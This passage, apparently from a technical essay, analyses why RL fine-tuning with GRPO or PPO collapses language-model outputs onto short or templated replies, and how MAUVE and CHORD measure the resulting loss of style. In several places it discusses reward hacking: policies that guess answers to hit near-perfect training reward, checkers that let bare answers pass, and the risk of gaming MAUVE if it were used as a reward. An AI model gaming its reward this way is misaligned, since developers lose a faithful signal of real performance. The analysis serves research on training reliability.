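GRPO's advantage calculation helps explain why one lucky answer could have so much influence. Each group contained eight responses. If only one is correct, its advantage is about +2.6 and the other seven get about −0.4 each. If seven are correct, each correct one gets about +0.4. A rare success on a hard problem gets about seven times the weight of an ordinary success on an easy one, even when the rare success is a guess.

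The same paper repeats the one-problem experiment for ten easy, ten medium and ten hard problems. Training on any one of the easy or medium problems raised MATH-500 accuracy from 64.0% by between 0.6 and 8 points. Three of the hard problems never produced a reward. The other seven reached a training reward of at least 0.98, but MATH-500 accuracy ended between 48.0% and 71.4%, with three runs below the starting accuracy. A nearly perfect training reward did not distinguish policies that had learned to solve the problem from those that had learned to guess its answer.

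The answer check was the same in every run, so it cannot explain the difference on its own. A check that looks only at the answer always lets a bare answer pass, but whether training leads to bare answers seems to depend on the problem. Some of the harmful problems had faulty answer keys. For a question about what a man spent on pills over 14 days, the key gives the cost of a single day. A comparable fault for the support firm would be a customer message with an incomplete account record, where the judge rejects every specific claim and only a vague reply passes.

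In this run, length fell before accuracy did, which would have given a developer some warning. A fall in length should prompt a closer look rather than an automatic stop, because responses also became shorter when the researchers trained the model on a whole set of easy problems, yet average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 30.9% to 33.6%.

This is also the closest match to the fault in the support firm's checklist. The answer checker correctly accepted the number, but the reward left out the reasoning, much as the firm's checklist leaves out the refund and the cause of the double charge.

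### What no run has shown directly

None of these runs used PPO. Given the effect of reward whitening in Huang and colleagues' PPO runs, terse output from a PPO baseline may reflect its settings as much as its reward. Many comparisons use settings taken from elsewhere. For example, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment*, trained their PPO baseline for Reddit summaries with the default settings of a public demonstration. That is reasonable for a baseline, but it makes such runs weak evidence about how a reward affects length.

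Separate experiments also found a loss of variety. In Yang and colleagues' GRPO runs with full medical checklists, the ordinary policy ended up writing template-like responses with low entropy, meaning they were much more predictable. Hiding a random part of the checklist during training preserved more of the variety. Le and colleagues also found slightly less varied wording after standard GRPO training, in a run they had chosen because it had not collapsed. A template can be any length, so variety can shrink while length stays normal, and a length chart would not show the loss.

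| Run | Algorithm | Cause | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | REINFORCE | Judge error | Nearly empty outputs can keep passing |
| Tan and colleagues | GRPO | Judge error | Separate samples can converge on one memorised passage |
| Le and colleagues | GRPO | Narrow criterion | One easy item among three can dominate training |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | GRPO | Poor training example | Bare answers can spread under an accurate but incomplete check |
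| Huang and colleagues | PPO | Optimiser setting | Text can get shorter when the scoring method stays the same |

No published run appears to combine PPO, a checklist with several items, short outputs and a measured drop in MAUVE. The runs in which outputs became short also lack a comparison with human writing. In mathematics, the damage shows up as wrong answers, which are easy to count. A support reply like Dana's second one contains no error, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the loss of style.

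A direct test would train a policy with PPO on the support firm's five criteria, using a judge that had already rejected empty and truncated replies. It would need several random seeds and would record length, divergence and MAUVE against unseen staff replies at every checkpoint. A second set of runs could replace the three presence criteria with ten and keep everything else the same. The checklist would be the likely cause if replies became shorter only under the first checklist. If they became shorter under both, the optimiser's settings would be the next thing to check.

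## Why the optimiser favours short passing answers

Training can favour short answers either because they are optimal for the objective the developers set or because the update steps deviate from that objective. It helps to work out which answers score best on the objective before looking at how PPO optimises it.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt *x*, a policy trained with a KL penalty maximises

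$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, finds the best policy in a few lines. Define a new distribution by multiplying each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}=\log\pi^*-R/\beta+\log Z$. When we substitute this into the KL term, the expected reward cancels and leaves

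$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

*Z* does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so π\* is the unique best policy. Training with a KL penalty amounts to fitting the policy to π\*, which is determined by the reference model, the reward and β.

Suppose the reference model answers Dana's message with a three-sentence reply 5% of the time and a ten-sentence reply 95% of the time. If both kinds earn the same reward, the exponentials cancel and the short share stays at 5% for every β. Lowering β lets the policy move further from the reference model, but changing the share of short replies would not raise the reward.

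Suppose the full replies score 0.07 less on average, the gap that came from assuming a 3% risk of each fault per sentence. The formula multiplies the odds of a short reply, which start at 5 to 95, by $e^{0.07/\beta}$. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 2 and the short share rises to 9.6%. At β = 0.01 the multiplier is about 1,100 and the share is 98.3%. Short and full replies are equally common at β ≈ 0.024. The penalty does not itself favour short replies, but when β is small, a gap of about a third of one criterion is enough for them to replace nearly all the full ones.

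In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) explain that, in general, equal rewards preserve the reference model's relative probabilities, however uneven, while linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. They note that at a KL weight (β) of 0.001, the best policy effectively has a single solution.

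The 98.3% figure comes from deducting 0.07 from every full reply. In the example, however, about 54% of the ten-sentence replies contain no fault and score 1, while the others lose 0.2 or 0.4. A policy that could distinguish the two groups would drop the faulty replies and keep the good ones, moving very little probability to short replies.

| β | Short share, equal rewards | Short share, policy can change only length | Short share, policy can also avoid faults |
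|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 5.0% | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 0.05 | 5.0% | 17.6% | 7.4% |
| 0.02 | 5.0% | 63.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.01 | 5.0% | 98.3% | 7.5% |

The last column applies the formula to each reply's own score. The second-to-last column is exact for a policy that can change how often it writes replies of each length but still makes as many faults at each length as before.

Avoiding the faults is also a better solution than writing short replies. A policy that wrote only the reference model's faultless replies, in their original proportions, would score 1 with a divergence of about 0.6. A policy that wrote only short replies would score 0.965 with a divergence of 3, so its objective would be lower at every β. The policy collapses onto short replies when writing less is easier to learn than writing accurately, which seems quite likely here. To write less, it only has to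 learn to stop after the polite close, whereas avoiding unsupported claims means checking each sentence against the account record.

### When the best distribution is out of reach

Dymetman's main argument is about this kind of second-best result when rewards are 0 or 1. As β approaches zero, π\* approaches the *filtered model*, which is the reference model restricted to passing answers, with their relative frequencies unchanged. (The same holds for a checklist score, with full marks in place of a pass.) This is about the best outcome a developer could hope for, but the optimiser can reach only distributions that its network can represent, and the filtered model may not be one of them.

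The comparison between two policies π and π′ then comes down to

$$J_\beta(\pi')-J_\beta(\pi)=(\mu'-\mu)-\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

where μ and μ′ are their pass rates. The smaller β is, the less the second term matters, and even a slight advantage in pass rate outweighs a large loss of variety. A network can get a near-perfect pass rate by memorising one passing answer. Spreading probability over all the passing answers in the right proportions is much harder, because every choice of word has to fit with the choices before it.

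Dymetman shows the effect in a model small enough to compute exactly. The outputs are strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a string passes if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 strings pass, and the reference model produces a passing one about 35% of the time. The policy chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, without access to the first.

At β = 0.2, the best policy that training found put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, the strings it could produce correctly by copying the previous symbol. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gives almost half of its probability to the six passing strings that the policy had dropped by then. The same limited policy could have stayed much closer to the filtered model, but one of the closer versions passed only 39% of the time.

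Modern language models have nothing like this handicap, and Dymetman calls the argument a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. But training at small β still collapsed even when he let the policy see both earlier symbols, so that it could represent the filtered model exactly. The steep early gains in pass rate pushed the policy to a single string before it got near the better solution. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

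The toy strings all have three symbols, so the example shows a collapse onto few answers, not necessarily short ones. The optimiser favours short answers only if they are the easy way to a high pass rate, as they are with the support firm's checklist. With the ten presence criteria of the longer checklist, it would favour a long template.

### When passing answers tie

Without a KL penalty, every distribution over passing answers is optimal, so which answers the policy ends up writing depends on the path training takes.

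Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this path leads to collapse. They simplify the policy to a list of possible answers, each with its own adjustable score, and let it follow the exact gradient of expected reward. For any two answers *i* and *j*,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j,$$

where *p* is an answer's current probability and *a* is its reward minus the policy's current average. Each answer's push is multiplied by its own probability. Of two equally good answers, the commoner one therefore grows faster, which makes it commoner still. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal.

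The policy drifts toward the more common kind of passing answer only while some answers fail, because failures keep the average reward below the reward for passing. If every answer passes, every *a* is zero and the policy stops changing. Suppose that 65% of answers are full and pass, 5% are short and pass, and 30% fail. Under this equation, by the time failures have dropped to 1%, the short share of passing answers has fallen from about 7% to 1.3%, because short answers were the rarer kind at the start.

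Whether short replies have the head start depends on what counts as one answer. If every exact text counts separately, the 5% of short replies might consist of 50 stock texts with a probability of 0.1% each, while the full replies spread over a million variants. Each stock text is then about a thousand times as probable as a typical full reply, and the equation gives it the advantage. Real networks fall between treating each text separately and treating similar texts as one answer, since an update that makes one reply more likely also affects similar replies. This may be part of why collapsed policies repeat short stock phrases, but nobody seems to have tested it on text like support replies.

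Sinha and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy to walk across a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions. Even with a bonus for randomness, the policy ended up putting most of its probability on one region.

Chance can also reduce variety after every answer passes. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, studied the simplest policy-gradient rule, which reinforces each passing answer it samples without subtracting the average reward. An answer sampled by chance therefore becomes more likely to be sampled again. They prove that, on average, the policy never moves closer to an even spread over the valid next steps. In their experiment, a small transformer learned to find paths through a graph with 100 nodes. Its training accuracy reached 100% and stayed there, but the number of different correct paths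 kept falling until it produced only one for each pair of endpoints. PPO and GRPO subtract an estimate of the average reward, so this drift should stop once every answer passes and the estimate is accurate. Errors in PPO's value model would presumably cause some drift to return.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, extend the argument to GRPO and two of its variants. They group answers into *strategies*, sets of answers that the same updates make more or less likely together, and prove that, with high probability, training without a divergence penalty concentrates on one strategy. Their proof assumes that accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1, so it too applies only while some answers still fail. In their mathematics runs, accuracy eventually dropped abruptly under all five training recipes, including two with a divergence penalty.

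They also prove that a penalty cannot rule out concentration. For any chosen level of concentration, the penalised optimum is at least that concentrated once the reward gap divided by β passes some finite threshold. For a support policy that can change only length, β must be about 0.0093 or less for 99% of replies to be short. If the best answers tie, the gap is zero, so the ratio never reaches the threshold for any β.

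Under a KL penalty, full replies always keep some probability, but it can be too small to matter. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) use this penalty and a randomness bonus to avoid collapse, and point out that the penalised optimum gives every action a non-zero probability. This follows from the formula for π\*, because the exponential of a finite number is never zero. But if β were 0.001 and the policy could change only length, full replies would keep a share of about 10⁻²⁹, so in practice no customer would see one.

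The penalty also changes how tied answers drift. It replaces an answer's reward with $R-\beta\log(p/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which falls as the answer becomes more common than it was in the reference model. Two tied answers therefore return to their original proportions if the policy can represent those proportions and training runs long enough. In practice, Wang, Shen and colleagues found that their runs with a KL penalty kept much more variety but lost some accuracy. Tied scores are therefore fairly safe under a working penalty, but a small, consistent gap in scores is still a risk, as is a tie without a penalty.

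### Does PPO add its own preference for short answers?

PPO's advantage formula multiplies the credit for a surprise by λ for each token further back. At the usual λ of 0.95, a token 30 places before the surprise gets 21% of the credit, and a token 150 places before it gets 0.05%.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this fading, together with averaging over tokens, makes PPO favour short responses whenever the reward is positive. Take a response of *T* tokens with a single reward *r* at the end, and leave out the KL penalty. Number the tokens from 0 and add up all their advantages. The surprise at token *k* counts once for that token and once, in faded form, for each token before it, so its total weight is

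$$w_k=1+\lambda+\dots+\lambda^k=\frac{1-\lambda^{k+1}}{1-\lambda}.$$

For a long response, the weight on the last token approaches 1/(1−λ), which is 20 at λ = 0.95. Write the last surprise as $D=r-V(s_{T-1})$, the reward minus what the value model expected just before the end. If the value estimate changes by at most ε between neighbouring tokens, the average advantage is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\hat A_t\;\approx\;\frac{D}{T(1-\lambda)}\;+\;\text{an error of at most }\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\lambda}.$$

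PPO's loss is proportional to minus this average, so a shorter response has a lower loss when *D* is positive and a higher loss when *D* is negative. With *D* = 0.15 and a flat value estimate, the average advantage is about 0.079 for a 30-token response and 0.020 for a 150-token response.

The update only changes token probabilities, so a lower loss on an existing short response does not by itself make the policy write short responses. However, the fading does affect those probabilities. If the value estimate is flat, the first token has an advantage of 0.034 in the 30-token reply but less than 0.0001 in the 150-token reply. PPO would therefore reinforce openings that lead to short passing replies much more than openings that lead to long ones.

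This argument depends on the value model being poor. The proof assumes that *D* has the same sign as the reward. Fatemi and colleagues justify this by arguing that the value model starts near zero and lags behind. Checklist scores make the assumption plausible early in training because they are never negative. A value model that starts at zero therefore underestimates every reply, and even an empty reply that gets 0.4 scores higher than predicted.

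An accurate value model has already predicted the score before the last token arrives, so *D* and the main term are both close to zero, and the error term matters more. With *D* = 0.15 and 150 tokens, the main term is certain to be larger only if the value estimate never changes by more than 0.001 from one token to the next. A useful value model's estimate changes by much more than that when an unsupported claim appears in the reply.

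When short and full replies earn the same scores on average, the effect also vanishes if the value model is right on average, because the average surprise is zero and stays zero when divided by length. If the value model is too low by 0.1 for every reply, the average surprise is +0.1 at either length, and dividing by length gives each token of a 30-token reply five times the upward push of a token in a 150-token reply. If the value model is too high, short replies get the larger push down.

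Centring the rewards has a similar effect. Subtracting 0.85 from every score leaves the best policy unchanged, because it lowers the scores of all replies equally. But a value model that starts at zero is then roughly right at the start, so most of the early push towards brevity should disappear. Developers can use this to find the cause of short replies fairly easily. If replies get shorter with raw scores but not with centred ones, the cause is probably the value model rather than the checklist.

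Fatemi and colleagues' PPO runs are consistent with their theory but do not prove it. In one run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response scored −0.5. Responses grew longer as the loss fell. An accurate value model would have predicted −0.5, leaving nothing to reinforce, so the actual value model's errors seem to have lasted long enough to affect training.

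In another run, the same model trained on eight problems from MATH, with a score of +1 for a correct answer. At a checkpoint that Fatemi and colleagues chose for its short responses, mean length on MATH-500 had fallen from 4,842 to 1,965 tokens and accuracy from 84.2% to 81.0%. The original model's correct answers averaged about 3,500 tokens, so replacing wrong answers with right ones can't fully explain the drop. However, its wrong answers averaged about 11,500 tokens, which suggests that long attempts failed more often. A real difference in reward between short and long attempts could therefore have shortened the responses without any effect from λ.

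The KL penalty can also temporarily favour short replies, because PPO penalises drift from the reference model at every token. Suppose the policy has drifted by 0.02 per token and β is 0.05. The total penalty is then 0.15 for a 150-token reply and 0.03 for a 30-token reply, and the difference of 0.12 is larger than the reward gap in the support example. The incentive is temporary because at the optimum the reward minus the total penalty is the same for every reply. Until training reaches that point, a policy can reduce its penalty either by moving back towards the reference model or by stopping sooner.

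### How GRPO compares

GRPO has no value model and no λ. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, and the standard version divides each response's contribution by its length. If two passing responses have the same positive advantage, each token in a 30-token response gets five times the weight of a token in a 150-token one. Fatemi and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the network's gradients, the first token of the shorter response gets stronger reinforcement. Among failing responses, longer ones are penalised less per token.

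Dividing by length in GRPO does not by itself favour short answers when short and long answers pass equally often, because the advantages are centred within each group. In a group with one pass and one fail of 30 tokens each, and one pass and one fail of 150 tokens each, the advantages are +1 for the passes and −1 for the fails. The net push is therefore 1/30 − 1/30 = 0 towards short answers and 1/150 − 1/150 = 0 towards long ones. Dividing by length speeds up the spread of short answers if they pass more often than long ones, and their removal if they pass less often.

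GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which may matter more when reward gaps are small. In the support example, scores have a standard deviation of about 0.12 before training. Dividing by this makes every reward difference about eight times as large while the penalty stays the same, so β = 0.1 acts roughly like β = 0.012. For a policy that can change only length, this raises the share of short answers from 9.6% to more than 90%. A β that is safe in PPO can therefore be far too weak in GRPO.

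Even then, the formula for π\* is only a rough guide to GRPO. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of applying the KL penalty. PPO subtracts the log-ratio from the reward, which gives the correct gradient on average when the samples come from the current policy. GRPO puts a different estimate of the divergence directly in the loss. This pulls each next-token choice towards the reference model but does not account for how an early token affects later drift, so, as Shah and colleagues point out, GRPO does not optimise the penalised objective its designers intended. PPO's gradient isn't exact either once it reuses a batch for several updates.

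In one GRPO run, Fatemi and colleagues trained a model on four problems that it never solved, so every advantage was zero and only the KL penalty was left. The model quickly converged on outputs of fewer than 80 tokens, although their chart tracks the shortest response, not the average. They suggest that shorter responses incur a smaller penalty. But when all scores are equal, the optimum of the exact objective is the reference model, which incurs no penalty, so the objective can't explain the short outputs. The training steps must have departed from it, perhaps because of the biased gradient or noise from early updates.

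A group of support replies that all score 5/5 would also leave GRPO with only the penalty. In the closest comparison, a run on eight problems that the model eventually solved every time, Fatemi and colleagues report only that progress stalled. Still, a developer who sees replies shrink while the scores within most groups are tied should check how the penalty is implemented before rewriting the checklist.

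## Measuring distance from the target style with MAUVE

In the support example, a formula gives the share of short replies. A developer with a real policy has no such formula, only two collections of text, one from the staff and one from the policy, which may differ in ways nobody thought to list. MAUVE, a metric introduced in 2021, compares the two collections and gives a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when they are more similar. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu et al., 2023) extends it to a family of related scores and proves bounds on the estimation error.

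### From two samples to one score

MAUVE first uses a language model that takes no part in the training to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar vectors. By default, the official package uses GPT-2-large and takes the model's internal state at the last token as the vector. MAUVE then pools the vectors from both collections and groups nearby ones into clusters. The fraction of staff replies that fall in each cluster gives a histogram *P*, and the fraction of policy replies gives a histogram *Q*.

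An obvious way to compare the histograms is the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k P_k\log(P_k/Q_k)$. But this becomes infinite as soon as the policy stops writing one kind of staff reply altogether, because some $Q_k$ is then zero. MAUVE avoids the problem by comparing each histogram with a mixture of the two, $M_\alpha=\alpha P+(1-\alpha)Q$. Each value of α between 0 and 1 gives one point,

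$$\big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M_\alpha)},\;e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M_\alpha)}\big),$$

where *c* is a scaling constant, 5 by default. The points form a curve, which the definition extends to (0, 1) and (1, 0). MAUVE is the area under it.

Each coordinate corresponds to a different kind of error. The first is low when the policy produces text atypical of the staff, and the second is low when the policy no longer produces text typical of them.

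Suppose there are only two clusters, full replies and short ones, and 95% of staff replies are full, so *P* = (0.95, 0.05). At β = 0.01, the best policy that could change only length wrote about 98% short replies, so *Q* = (0.02, 0.98). The even mixture of the two is (0.485, 0.515), and the divergence from it is 0.567 for *Q* and 0.522 for *P*. Multiplying these by −5 and taking exponentials gives the point (0.06, 0.07). At β = 0.1, where *Q* was about (0.90, 0.10), the point is (0.98, 0.98). Repeating the calculation for every α gives the whole curve and its area.

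| Policy's share of short replies | Point at the even mixture | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (same as staff) | (1.00, 1.00) | 1.00 |
| 10% | (0.98, 0.98) | over 0.99 |
| 20% | (0.89, 0.85) | 0.96 |
| 50% | (0.57, 0.42) | 0.51 |
| 98% | (0.06, 0.07) | 0.02 |

As the policy's share of short replies grows, MAUVE hardly moves at first and then drops steeply. When the share doubles from 5% to 10%, the score falls by less than 0.002. Simply counting short replies is much more sensitive. With 500 replies on each side, there would be about 25 short replies from the staff and 50 from the policy, a gap of three standard errors. MAUVE is more useful for differences that the developer did not know to count.

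MAUVE also falls when the policy's replies become less varied, even if each reply is fine on its own. Suppose half of the staff's replies explain a charge and half offer a phone call, but the policy only ever explains the charge. Every reply it writes could have come from the staff, yet MAUVE is about 0.28. The ends of the curve show which error is larger. The first coordinate is 0.03 where the mixture equals *P*, because the policy writes explanations twice as often as the staff do. The second coordinate is 0 where the mixture equals *Q*, because the policy never offers a phone call.

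The lowest possible score at *c* = 5 is 1/252, or about 0.004. This is the area under the curve when the two collections share no cluster, in which case the curve consists of the points $((1-\alpha)^5,\alpha^5)$. MAUVE therefore can't distinguish between very bad policies. To follow training while scores are this low, a developer can use another summary from Pillutla and colleagues, the *frontier integral*, which averages the divergences over all values of α without the exponential. It is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms with no overlap.

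### Running the comparison

The support firm could hold back 2,000 customer messages with the staff's replies and divide them at random into two sets, A and B. The staff's replies to set A are the reference. The firm scores the policy's replies to set B against this reference. As a baseline, it scores the staff's replies to set B in the same way. If the policy answered set A instead, its replies would cover the same bills and refunds as the reference, which would give it an unfair advantage over the baseline.

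The baseline is necessary because human text does not score 1 against other human text. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 0.95 between sets of 500 web passages. A policy that scored 0.93 in that setting would be close to the best possible score.

Advice on sample size varies. Hugging Face's *Update the description in README* recommends at least 500 to 1,000 texts on each side. *RankGen* (Krishna, Chang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a model that ranks candidate continuations of a passage, followed the package's advice to use at least 5,000 texts when comparing models. It used 7,713 in every run because scores tend to fall as the number of texts grows. Scores from 1,000 and 5,000 replies are therefore not comparable, even if the policy and staff are the same.

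The number of clusters also matters. Pillutla and colleagues show that, with *n* texts on each side and *k* clusters, the expected error of the frontier integral is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{k/n}+k/n+1/k.$$

The last term of the bound is the detail lost by treating all the texts in a cluster as alike. Adding clusters shrinks this term but increases the first two, because each cluster then contains fewer texts. By default, the package uses one cluster for every ten texts on each side, so *k/n* stays at 0.1 however many texts the developer collects. Collecting more texts at this setting therefore makes the clusters finer but leaves the first two terms unchanged. A developer who wants steadier scores could fix the number of clusters and add texts.

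MAUVE scores can vary noticeably between runs. In one of Krishna and colleagues' settings, five runs with the same model and sampling method scored between 0.759 and 0.803, so a difference of 0.02 between two checkpoints could easily be noise. Liu and colleagues averaged each score over five random starts of the clustering. The support firm could do the same, and also sample the policy's replies more than once, because restarting the clustering shows only part of the variation.

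The embedding model, number of clusters, scaling constant, maximum length and policy's sampling temperature should be the same for every checkpoint and for the baseline. Formatting can also affect the score. Liu and colleagues collapsed line breaks and repeated spaces in one experiment because raw line breaks could have counted as a difference in the writing. Staff emails often carry automatic signatures and legal notices, and a policy that leaves these out may get a low score for reasons unrelated to style. The risk is greater with the default embedding, which comes from the last token.

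### Why shorter text can score higher or lower

Krishna and colleagues note that MAUVE is higher for shorter generations. If that were always true, MAUVE would be useless for detecting length collapse, because a policy could improve its score by writing less.

*Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025), an engineering study, seems to show the opposite. It compared sections of planning documents for an unmanned military vehicle written by three language models with sections written by human experts. The first set of prompts gave little direction, the second asked for more specific content, and the third also limited the length to match the expert's section. GPT-4's MAUVE scores were 0.0000, 0.0000 and 0.9137. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude also rose from almost zero, to 0.9749 and 0.9932 respectively. Before the prompts set a length limit, a request for a "brief" answer had once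 produced five paragraphs.

The two findings concern different comparisons. Krishna and colleagues shortened both the human text and the model's, and a model has less room to depart from human writing in a short passage. Topcu and colleagues changed the length of only the model's sections, and the score rose because those sections now matched the experts' in length. In a length collapse, the policy's replies shrink while the staff's stay the same length, so the mismatch should lower the score.

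Liu and colleagues' data partly support the first finding. They cut the output of six models and the matching human text to various lengths. All six models scored lower at 384 tokens than at 128, as Krishna and colleagues would predict. GPT-2-large, for example, fell from 0.70 to 0.58. But between 384 and 512 tokens, GPT-2-large rose to 0.83 and ELF-L dropped from 0.73 to 0.06. The human baseline stayed at 0.94 or 0.95 throughout, so a steady baseline does not guarantee that the models' scores or ranking will hold at another length.

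Topcu and colleagues' figures show a large effect but not its exact size. With only 52 pairs of texts, the package's default would give five clusters. Their zeros also can't have come from the standard score, which never falls below 0.004 with the scaling constant *c* = 5. A printed 0.0000 would need a *c* of about 9 or more, or some other change to the calculation.

Krishna and colleagues kept the outputs of all the methods they compared to roughly equal lengths, between 70 and 80 words. That is sensible for comparing ways of sampling from a model, but it would remove most of the effect the support firm is looking for. The firm should calculate MAUVE twice for both the policy and the baseline, first with replies at their natural length and then with the replies and the reference texts cut to the same number of sentences. If the policy's score is far below the baseline's at natural length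 but close to it after the cut, length explains most of the difference. If it stays far below, the sentences themselves have changed as well.

When both texts are cut to three sentences, the policy's text may include its polite close, while the staff's reply to Dana stops in the middle of the explanation. The default embedding comes from the end of the text, so this difference alone could lower the score. Removing the closing sentence from both texts before cutting them avoids the problem.

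Embedding the prompt and reply as one text, as some evaluations do, can hide a length collapse, so the firm should embed the replies alone. If a message and account record take up 300 tokens, a 30-token reply makes up only 9% of the text, and an embedding that averages over all the tokens will mostly reflect the prompt. The clusters may then separate billing questions from delivery questions, which both sides contain in equal numbers whatever the replies look like. Last-token embeddings give more weight to the reply, but the package reads only the first 1,024 tokens by default. If the prompt alone fills that limit, the metric compares only prompts and the policy gets an excellent score.

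### Differences that MAUVE misses

MAUVE treats all the texts in a cluster as alike. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, show what this leaves out. They split the divergence between two distributions over texts into two parts,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,q_{\text{text}})=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\text{the average divergence within clusters}.$$

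The second part is never negative, and the metric drops it. If the cluster for double charges contains 50 different staff replies and 50 copies of one policy reply, the two histograms match perfectly for that cluster. The clustering algorithm may give such a heavily repeated reply its own cluster, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Pimentel and colleagues altered texts to find out which properties of a text determine its cluster. Reordering the sentences had a noticeable effect. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" had little effect, even though no human writes that way. They suggest that this helps explain why MAUVE works for strong models, whose grammar is rarely the problem. It also means that someone could raise the score without making the text more human, so selecting checkpoints by MAUVE or using it as a reward would risk a new form of reward hacking.

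Their other main finding is that MAUVE works because of the clusters rather than the curve. Standard divergences between the same two histograms agreed with human judgements about as well as MAUVE did, and sometimes better. Later experiments by Pillutla and colleagues are consistent with this. The divergences they tried ranked models in the same order, but when they replaced the language model's embeddings with simple comparisons of character strings, the score missed known differences in quality. The choice of embedding therefore deserves more attention than the choice of divergence.

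When the firm embeds only the replies, the score also does not measure whether each reply fits its prompt. If the firm shuffled the staff's replies at random, Dana could receive an answer about somebody else's parcel, but the score would stay the same because the collection of replies would not have changed.

Text with wrong facts can also get a high score. Topcu and colleagues had reviewers compare their best-scoring set, Claude's sections at 0.9932, with the experts' text. The experts had put the unit cost of the vehicle at $0.6 million, while Claude's sections put it at $383 million and elsewhere gave the total cost of owning the whole fleet as $25 million. More than half of the model's answers to 35 similar questions stated detailed requirements at a stage when the document should only have described needs. The sections still scored near 1 because they had the vocabulary and layout of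 expert writing.

### When incoherent text outscores better writing

Liu and colleagues found a more serious problem, because it affects the ranking of whole models. They compared two GPT-2 models, which write one token at a time, with four models that generate all parts of a passage together. Two of the four, SEDD and MDLM, often produced text that wandered between topics or repeated itself, yet they scored 0.89 and 0.87 on MAUVE, compared with 0.81 and 0.77 for the GPT-2 models.

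Human readers disagreed with that order. Two annotators compared 60 pairs of human and generated passages without knowing the source. They preferred the human passage in 47.5% of judgements against GPT-2 and in 88.8% against the other four models. Ten pairs per model are too few to rank individual systems, but the gap between GPT-2 and the other models is large.

To address this, Liu and colleagues developed another metric, CHORD. It places each passage inside a request that asks a language model, Qwen3.5-27B by default, to sum up the passage in one word, considering its coherence and the order of its ideas. It does not use the word that the model would produce. Instead it takes the model's internal state at the end of the request as the vector for the passage. It then compares the two sets of vectors directly, without clusters. With *g* for the vectors of generated texts and *r* for those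 of human texts, the distance is

$$\text{CHORD}=\operatorname{mean}k(g,g')+\operatorname{mean}k(r,r')-2\operatorname{mean}k(g,r),\qquad k(a,b)=e^{-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The function *k* is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. If the two sets are alike, generated texts are on average as similar to human texts as texts within each set are to one another, so the terms cancel. A larger result means a greater distance between the sets. The constant σ sets the scale and comes from a separate sample of human texts so that it stays the same in every comparison.

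Liu and colleagues tested the metrics by damaging 500 human passages in nine ways, such as adding contradictions or shuffling words. As a control, they had a model paraphrase the passages without changing their meaning. They expressed every result in standard deviations of the differences between ordinary sets of human text, and for MAUVE they used the frontier integral. With its default GPT-2 embedding, MAUVE moved by 27.6 for contradictions, 27.3 for paraphrases and only 1.1 for shuffling the words within sentences. CHORD moved by 84.3 for contradictions, 6.0 for paraphrases and 740 for shuffling.

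MAUVE responded reliably more to damage than to paraphrasing in 8 of 40 combinations of damage and severity, and CHORD did so in 38. Most of the difference came from the embedding. When Liu and colleagues applied CHORD's vector comparison to GPT-2 embeddings, it detected only three of the nine kinds of damage, while clustering CHORD's own embeddings detected all nine. A developer can therefore keep MAUVE's calculation and replace GPT-2-large with a better embedding model.

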